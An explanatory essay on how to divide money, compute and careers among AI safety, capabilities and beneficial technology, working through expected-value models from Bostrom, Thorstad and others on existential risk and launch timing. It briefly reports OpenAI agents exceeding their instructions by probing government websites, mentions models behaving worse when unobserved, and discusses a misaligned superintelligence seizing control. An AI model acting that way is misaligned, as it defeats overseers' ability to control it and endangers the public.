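# Choosing between AI safety, AI capabilities and beneficial technology when the risks are uncertain

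## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Choosing between artificial intelligence (AI) safety, AI capabilities and beneficial technology means deciding how to divide money, computing power and careers among projects that could change the course of AI, when nobody can say with confidence how likely the worst and best results are. Economists treat the choice as a trade-off between growth and survival, and philosophers treat it as a question about risk and whose welfare counts. Companies that build AI face it when they set budgets and schedules, and many individuals face it when they choose a job. People disagree about facts, such as how much research can reduce the danger, and about values. Separating these disagreements requires a few terms, mostly from economics and from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

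The choice became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when leading AI companies held back some of their own work. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It did so hours after disclosing that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The pause lasted eleven days, according to AWP's *Nach Hacks*. On 30 November Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*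 (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits that companies would not cross until researchers can better understand and monitor their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Some critics want a full stop, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridiculed Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before letting each new frontier model help build more capable successors.

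### Four ways to spend effort

*Safety work* is research, engineering or policy that aims to make harm from AI less likely. One example is designing tests to find out whether a model behaves worse when it appears to be unobserved. Safety work includes alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and guarding models against theft.

*Capabilities work* makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it sooner. An engineer who finds a way to train a large model with half the computing power is doing capabilities work even if nobody intends to build a stronger model, because the company can use the saved computing power to train one.

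The third option is to build technology that helps people in other ways. A *beneficial application*, such as a medical treatment or a teaching tool, directly improves lives, with or without AI. *Protective technology*, such as sensors that detect new pathogens in city sewage, lowers the danger from other technologies.

*Work outside AI* covers everything else a person might do about the world's problems, such as negotiating limits on nuclear weapons.

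Some jobs belong to two of these categories. A researcher who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Security work can overlap too. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was replacing outside software with its own, with Claude's help. This is safety work because it protects a dangerous asset. If Anthropic shared the software, it would also be protective technology, and a less capable Claude would presumably have been less help in writing it. A job's value depends on what the work changes, so it is hard to judge from the job title.

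### Four kinds of future

*Catastrophe* here means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a laboratory should divide its computing power, likewise treats the loss of human control over AI as an "absorbing" state, the mathematical term for one that is never left.

*Dystopia* is a future in which humanity survives but life stays bad, or far worse than it could have been. One example is a worldwide dictatorship that no one can overthrow.

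In an *ordinary future*, life goes on much as in recent history, with progress, setbacks and mistakes that people can still correct. A *very good future* is much better than that. It might begin as Amodei hopes, with cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and much faster economic growth.

The border between dystopia and an ordinary future is not sharp. Someone who thinks a very good future was within reach may count a comfortable but stagnant world as a dystopia, because it is far worse than it could have been, while someone with lower hopes will call it ordinary. So two people who expect the same events can report different probabilities of dystopia.

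### Credence and expected value

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. A credence is *imprecise* when the person can defend only a range, such as a 30% to 60% chance that a new restaurant will still be open in five years. Credences about AI catastrophe are often imprecise, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely it is.

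*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in 200 of winning £100 has an expected value of 50p, so a buyer who pays £1 loses 50p on average. The same arithmetic works when the outcomes are possible futures and their value is measured in welfare, although there are other decision rules for cases where nobody can defend a probability.

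Suppose that outcome *i* has probability *p* and value *v*, and that an action *a* changes the probability by Δ*p*. Without the action, the expected value is the sum of *p* × *v* over all the outcomes. With it, the expected value is the sum of (*p* + Δ*p*) × *v*. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the changes. An action can also bring good things forward or push them back without altering which kind of future arrives, and a further term *T* stands for that:

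$$V(a) = \sum_i \Delta p_i(a)\, v_i + T(a)$$

The probabilities add up to one, so the changes in them add up to zero, and any reduction in the probability of catastrophe raises the total probability of the other outcomes by the same amount. The table shows the arithmetic for an imaginary safety programme, using invented numbers and a scale on which catastrophe has a value of 0 and a very good future has a value of 100.

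| Outcome | Value | Probability without the programme | Probability with it | Change × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 10% | 8% | 0 |
| Dystopia | −50 | 10% | 11% | −0.5 |
| Ordinary future | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Very good future | 100 | 30% | 31% | +1.0 |

The programme has a value of +0.5. If it shifted both percentage points of probability from catastrophe to dystopia, its value would be −1.0, so it would do harm even though it made extinction less likely. That result depends on rating dystopia as worse than extinction, which many people would dispute. If the programme also delayed useful technology, and this reduced its value by 0.2 on the same scale, its value would fall from +0.5 to +0.3.

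### Why the change in a probability matters

People often argue for a cause by pointing to the size of the danger. The formula contains no term for the size of a danger, only for the difference an action makes to it. Compare two jobs, each aimed at a disaster worth 0 whose absence is worth 100:

- The risk is 40%, and the job lowers it to 39.9%: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.
- The risk is 2%, and the job lowers it to 1%: 0.01 × 100 = 1.

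The job aimed at the smaller danger does ten times as much good.

Amodei (2026) makes the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If the chance were fixed, every Δ*p* would be zero and safety work would be worthless however high the risk. He also makes the much stronger claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. The objection is fair, because few people dispute that choices affect the risk, but a claim about how far they can lower it needs evidence.

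The level of a risk still matters indirectly, because it affects how large a change is possible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* adds up the danger over the whole period of AI development into a single number, the cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of surviving is e<sup>−*H*</sup>, and the probability of catastrophe is one minus that. The paper's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is not a forecast and corresponds to an *H* of ln 4, or about 1.39. If some piece of safety work cuts *H* by one hundredth, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 0.35 percentage points from a starting risk of 75%, by about 0.1 points from 10%, and by only about 0.05 points from 99%. On this formula, the same proportional cut in *H* lowers the probability of catastrophe most when the risk is near 63%, and less when catastrophe is either unlikely or almost certain.

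### When good things arrive

Medicine gives the clearest example of the term *T*. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, a cure that arrives two years sooner saves up to 200,000 lives, even if the long-run future is the same. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure for it arrived.

Capabilities work may affect the probabilities, as safety work does, as well as the timing term. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, so less safety progress is likely by the time each new level arrives. If so, capabilities work raises the probability of catastrophe as well as bringing benefits forward. This argument rests on reasoning, not measurement,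 and its strength depends on what researchers can do with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used it to advance alignment.

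### Marginal value, and three kinds of chooser

*Marginal value* is the difference that one more unit of work makes, compared with what would have happened without it. The first lifeguard on a crowded beach may save several lives in a summer, while the eleventh may save none, even though lifeguarding is just as important. If ten other people had applied for the first post, the person who got it made less difference than the number of people they rescued would suggest. The marginal value of effort also depends on who is making it, and a society, a laboratory and a person face different problems.

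A society must decide how much of its income to spend on AI safety, knowing that the tenth billion buys less protection than the first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of AI catastrophe, weighs that risk against faster growth in consumption and concludes that society invests far too little in safety. The result holds even with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. Because this assumption favors growth, the conclusion is more persuasive. But the model ignores uncertainty about the discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future welfare, and it cannot vary people's dislike of risk separately from their willingness to trade present consumption for future consumption. Its finding that more safety spending is worthwhile is therefore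 more reliable than any exact figure for how much to spend.

A laboratory's scarce resource is computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, giving safety a larger share builds knowledge that lowers the hazard at each level of capability. It also slows the laboratory's research, so the laboratory spends more months at each level, and some dangers accumulate with every month. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is and how the hazard changes as systems grow stronger. A laboratory must also choose among safety projects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. This is sensible only if progress comes without large sudden jumps and safety research speeds up along with everything else, both of which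 the paper assumes. Rivals also complicate the decision. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, ABC News reported.

A person has only one career and can seldom divide it among several causes. Amodei, for example, started as a biologist looking for treatments and joined the AI field in 2014 because he believed AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. Its risks then led him to ask whether he should work in the field at all. One person's effort is too small to change the returns to a whole field, so someone choosing a job can take everyone else's work as given and look for the place where one more worker would do the most good. The best choice for a person can therefore differ from the best choice for a society. Suppose a country would do best with 5% of its researchers in safety.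 If 6% already work there, a newcomer with no special talent for safety should work elsewhere. If only 1% do, the same newcomer should probably join them, even though most of the country's researchers should do other work.

### Whose welfare counts

The values in the formula depend on whose welfare they include. A *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever is chosen. An *impersonal view* also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice. For example, a couple may be deciding whether to have a child who would probably be happy. On a person-affecting view, the child's future happiness is no reason to have the child, because no one would be deprived of it if the child were never born. On an impersonal view it is a reason, though the couple's own wishes may outweigh it.

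For AI, the difference is enormous. About eight billion people are alive now. If the population stayed at that size for another 10,000 years and people lived for 80 years, about a trillion more people would live. On either view, the loss from extinction includes the remaining years of the eight billion, but the trillion future lives add to it only on the impersonal view. A delay in medical progress, by contrast, would mainly harm people alive now.

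This is why two people who accept the same probabilities can reach opposite conclusions about speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance on when to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares the project to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He concludes that, on those terms, "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting." In a note to the online version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective as well but left it for future work, and that judging the best timing all things considered would involve factors the paper does not cover.

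## The case for putting safety first

The best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed starts from a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom observed that stars are already burning energy that a more advanced civilisation could use to support people. Energy burned before humanity spreads beyond Earth can support no one, so every delay reduces the number of people who could be supported.

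### Why a permanent loss outweighs a delay

Bostrom estimated the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If about 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around each one, 10<sup>23</sup> people could be alive at once, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. The figure rises to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second if computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds. Bostrom takes the impersonal view and assumes these lives would be worth living.

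The argument so far favours faster technology, but galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A delay therefore loses only a small part of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future would last a billion years and every year has the same value, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 1% of the whole, or 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that such a reduction would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

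He stated the result for *existential risk*, the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The term covers catastrophe and the worst, most lasting dystopias. He summed up the practical advice for utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

The case for putting safety first holds even if the future is much shorter than a billion years. If it lasts only 1,000 years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of about ten years, far longer than Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. Discounting future benefits weakens the case more. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds with some discounting, but at a rate of 1% a year, the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of only about one year. He also granted that someone with a person-affecting view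 must weigh safety against speed.

### What one safety career might achieve

Bostrom's calculation estimates the value of reducing existential risk by one percentage point, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve such a reduction. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on an online forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time), estimates how much one additional AI safety worker lowers the risk. It measures the reduction in microdooms, each of which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe.

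The calculation assumes that 350 people work on AI safety and that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount, here about 1.2 percentage points. If *n* people work in the field now, and *N* people would achieve a total reduction of *R*, one more worker achieves about:

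$$\Delta p \approx \frac{R}{n \ln N}$$

With these inputs the result is 0.20 / (350 × 11.5), or just under 50 in a million. The post reports 49.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year university student choosing a career, uses much more sceptical inputs. The student expected only 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence arrived, and counted them as 1.7 because beginners produce less. The last row for this estimate is the product of its stated inputs.

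| Input | *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Above 20% | 0.75% |
| What the work can avert | 20 percentage points with 100,000 workers | 5% of the risk per doubling of research |
| Size of the field | 350 workers | About 1,100 workers and 15,000 researcher-years |
| Returns to added work | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
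| Share nobody else would have done | 100% | 30% |
| Risk averted by one career | 49 in a million | About 0.02 in a million |

The results differ by a factor of about 2,700. Doubling the effort removes 1.2 percentage points of risk on the optimistic inputs and less than 0.04 on the sceptical ones, which accounts for a factor of 32. Another factor of 25 arises because the student's short career is a much smaller share of the field's work. The rest comes from assuming that other people would have done 70% of the student's work anyway.

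Some of these inputs matter less than they seem to. If it would take ten million workers to avert the 20 points, the estimate falls only from 49 microdooms to about 35, because the ideal workforce enters the formula through a logarithm. The size of the field matters more, but people can count it. Nobody has measured the share of the risk that safety work can avert, and the result is proportional to that share. The student chose 5% after finding a forum comment that suggested 5–10%. If the true share is near zero, so is the value of the career. Some readers of the estimate objected that the share could even be negative, because safety research can make AI easier to sell.

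The result is also proportional to the chance of catastrophe, which the student got wrong. The student meant the 0.75% to reflect the views of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Correcting the error would make the career's estimated value 33 times as high. The student left the post unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* also gives a wide range, from one life saved per year of work to one life saved per five minutes.

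These estimates are too rough to rank two good careers, but they show that the case for safety doesn't have to depend on benefits to distant generations. Even 0.02 in a million, multiplied by the eight billion people alive now, comes to about 150 lives. A model by the economist Charles Jones also supports large spending on safety without relying on benefits to future generations.

### Why high risk can make safety less valuable

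In Bostrom's argument, survival secures the whole future. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that surviving this century is worth much less if the next one is equally dangerous.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value and brings a 20% chance of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries of value on average, counting this one. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 centuries. Now suppose the risk is 2% in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect 50 centuries on average, and halving this century's risk adds 0.01 × 50, which is again 0.5. Removing this century's risk adds one century in both cases.

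A cut in risk of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% per century, but only five years when it is 20%. Bostrom valued the same cut at over 10 million years.

Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20%. Even cutting the risk in every future century by 90% would be worth just 45 times as much as the present century if the risk starts at 20%.

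If the risk stays constant, the objection is sound, and the benefit of reducing the risk is no longer astronomical. But five more years of life for all of humanity is still an enormous benefit, and Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

### Errors in the moral mathematics

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates also contain errors. One of the estimates he criticizes is a later calculation by Bostrom, in which Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, or 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Bostrom reasoned that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

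That reduction is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average less than about two in a million. Starting from a risk of 20% per century, people would have to make every century about 100,000 times safer, and those alive today have little control over later centuries.

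Estimates of how many future years of life a safety programme saves are also too high if they ignore other dangers, because people saved from one disaster may still die in another. Thorstad reworked a study of a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Under the study's most favourable model, the programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. The cost rises to between $50 and $200 with a total existential risk of 20% per century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in the present century. The same correction applies to AI safety, because a world with well-behaved AI could still suffer a nuclear war.

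Thorstad's last correction is to the assumption, made in many estimates, that humanity will keep its numbers near the most that Earth or the galaxy can support. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and one projection he cites puts all future births at no more than 20 to 30 billion. On that projection, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at most 300 lives, not 100 million. This is the weakest of his corrections, because it extends present birth rates over many centuries and leaves out digital minds, which make up most of the lives in Bostrom's largest figures.

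### The time of perils

Defenders of the long-term argument reply that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, the risk falls, and surviving this century can lead to a long future.

*High risk, low reward* includes a model of this reply. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life.

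| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the period of danger is short and the risk falls very far afterwards. If 50 dangerous centuries lay ahead, humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety, and protecting this century would do little to change that.

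Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in existential risk. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a hundredfold reduction. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken control of Earth. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on staying alive. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that the model depends on safety research cutting risk exponentially and fast enough. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, although each country has a reason to leave the spending on safety to others.

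He sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI safety, which is that AI itself ends the danger. Part of the danger from AI may be a *step risk*, which comes with an advance no matter how quickly people make it, rather than a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as a condition lasts. Humanity might then face the greatest danger only once, when it first builds superintelligence, and could afterwards use trustworthy systems to guard against other threats.

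In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives a reason to doubt that alignment alone would end the time of perils. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence confers and how much easier it makes creating dangerous technologies. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants could help a murderous user design a pathogen. The world would therefore also need a lasting way to restrain people who misuse such systems, which could bring about a dystopia if it meant giving one authority control over everyone.

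The time of perils hypothesis can affect the calculation even if it is probably false. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to two centuries of 20% risk followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance to a 20% risk in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries in the first scenario and 0.1 in the second. The expected value is therefore 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 16 centuries, almost all of it from the scenario the person considers unlikely.

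### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Critics worry that if expected value is the only guide, a large enough prize outweighs any amount of doubt. A stranger could demand someone's wallet, promise a fantastic reward tomorrow, and keep raising the promised amount until the trade looked worthwhile. Philosophers call being willing to accept such trades *fanaticism*, and they suspect that appeals to 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second encourage it.

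Advocates of safety work answer that the risk of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, and that people buy insurance against much less likely events. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* reports that forecasters with strong records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists in the relevant fields put it at 3%. The median answer in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* estimates a 2.76% chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years and supports safety work on that basis.

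The answer works well for a society. If doubling the safety workforce lowered the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would be an ordinary public investment with a good chance of mattering. The answer works less well for one worker, whose chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny on either career estimate. But voters and aircraft inspectors also have only a small chance of making the difference, and few people call them fanatics. The stranger's offer is absurd because the prize grows to overcome disbelief. An argument that counts only the eight billion people alive now avoids the charge of fanaticism because that number is fixed, but an argument that needs 10<sup>23</sup> future people is still open to it.

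The answer also depends on the risk estimates being roughly right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the main arguments for AI risk weaken the case for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million rather than 1% has 10,000 times less reason to work on preventing it.

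## The case for reaching advanced AI sooner

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes. People who want advanced AI sooner see those deaths as the harm of waiting. Bostrom accepted enormous delays for a small cut in existential risk in *Astronomical Waste*, but he has since worked out this opposing argument in detail. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today, who would not benefit from a cure for ageing that arrived after their deaths.

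### How much risk a longer life would justify

Bostrom assumes that people alive today would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He supposes that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

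Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if:

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

The chance of success, 1 − *x*, must exceed 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so *x* must be below about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. If people face a constant yearly death rate *m*, they live for another 1/*m* years on average. Write *m*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> for the death rate and quality of life without superintelligence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> for the same things after a successful launch. Launching is better if:

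$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing is hard to treat. The acceptable risk then falls to one third, so the 97% figure depends on a medical forecast as much as on any view about AI. The formula also assumes that every failure means death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would raise the acceptable risk, or lower it if the survivors' lives were bad enough.

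An average doesn't show how unevenly the years would be spread. At a risk of 97%, launching gives people 42 expected years instead of 40, but in 97 cases out of 100 everyone dies at once. Bostrom notes in a footnote that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. One reader pointed out that killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would therefore score the same, and that most people would find this horrible. The reader thought a 97% chance of killing everyone was even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because a surviving 3% could start again.

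In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even when the expected results are the same. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it means nobody should base policy on the 97% figure.

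Bostrom's later models account for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would accept the gamble if the chance of winning were above 60%, and would still accept a 93% risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40.

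In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that people's preferences are anything like this. He expects that the average person, if asked, would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people's answers to such a strange question might not be stable. But the health-economics estimates concern lifespans within ordinary experience, so applying them to 1,400 years is also a guess.

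### Choosing a launch date

Waiting can make a launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. A yearly fall of one tenth corresponds to an *r* of about 0.105. People go on dying at the ordinary rate in the meantime, so expected remaining life, if the launch happens after *t* years, is:

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

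The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If the logarithm is zero or negative, launching at once is best. Otherwise people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), which is 18.6% when safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The table shows some of Bostrom's results.

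| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 1% of itself each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success only from 50% to 50.5%, while 2.5% of the population dies. If the risk shrinks by 90% a year, it reaches about 1% in 1.7 years, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits are justified at rates between these, when each year brings a worthwhile improvement but the work takes many years.

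That 2.5% death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by turning 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the people alive. Most people are not yet old, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. The best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years when his formula uses the real death rate.

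The results also depend on discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years in today's terms, and the 40 years without superintelligence about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%. When the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 1% a year, the best launch date moves from today to 29 years away. But discounting can also favour speed. If life after a successful launch were ten times as good, an impatient person would want it soon, and launching at once would again be best in the same case.

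Some readers objected that medicine might lengthen life without superintelligence, and that Bostrom had not estimated how likely this was. He did model what would follow if it happened. If AGI were available now with a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, assuming a 3% discount rate and diminishing value for extra years of life. In that scenario, if medicine had already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a 1.5% discount rate. He agreed in his reply that longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but he thought progress had been slow so far. Because he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, the tables that favour an early launch leave out one of the main benefits of waiting.

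### Fast development and a short pause

In the models so far, safety research improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once AGI existed, because researchers could study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. They would solve the easier problems first, so progress would then slow.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years with AGI, then by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five years. The best pause before launch is therefore about four months if the starting risk is 5%, nine months if it is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%.

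Suppose people could also speed up the development of AGI. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is still 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, speeding up development brings no gain.

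The plan to build AGI quickly and then pause is dangerous if the pause doesn't happen. With a starting risk of 50%, building AGI at once and pausing for 1.3 years leaves a risk of about 26% at launch. Waiting the full five years for AGI and then launching without a pause leaves about 39%. Building AGI at once and launching without a pause leaves the full 50%. With rivals only a few months behind, the leading developer could not pause alone for 1.3 years without being overtaken.

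A longer pause would need help from competitors or governments, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. A government might exempt military projects, which would move work away from public oversight. Computing hardware could keep improving during a ban, and progress might then be explosive when the ban ended. The system for enforcing a worldwide ban could become oppressive, or a temporary halt could become permanent. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes are. They are reasons to design a pause carefully, and equally reasons not to rely on a late pause to make fast development safe.

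Safety tests can also improve the timing of a launch. In another model, the decision-maker does not know the starting risk, which could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and more dangerous systems fail tests more often. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. In both, the decision-maker does better by acting on test results than by fixing a date in advance, provided that a bad result can stop the launch.

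### Counting the people who come later

Leaving out future generations changes the answer more than any other choice in the paper. A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom summarises, considers only whether humanity survives. Humanity faces a background danger *h* each year from everything except superintelligence, and superintelligence would end that danger if the launch succeeded. If *p*(*t*) is the risk of launching after *t* years, the chance of surviving both dangers is:

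$$S(t)=e^{-ht}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

This is greatest when the chance of a safe launch, 1 − *p*(*t*), is growing at the proportional rate *h*. Waiting is worthwhile while that chance is growing faster than *h*.

In Binder's model, the best launch date depends on the launch risk and on other dangers to humanity. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best date is about 29 years away, when the launch risk is just under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of decline, Bostrom's timing formula gives a delay of eight months, because it also counts ordinary deaths during the wait, while Binder's model counts only human extinction. If the other dangers were ten times as great, the delay in Binder's model would shrink to about eight years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly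 concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise.

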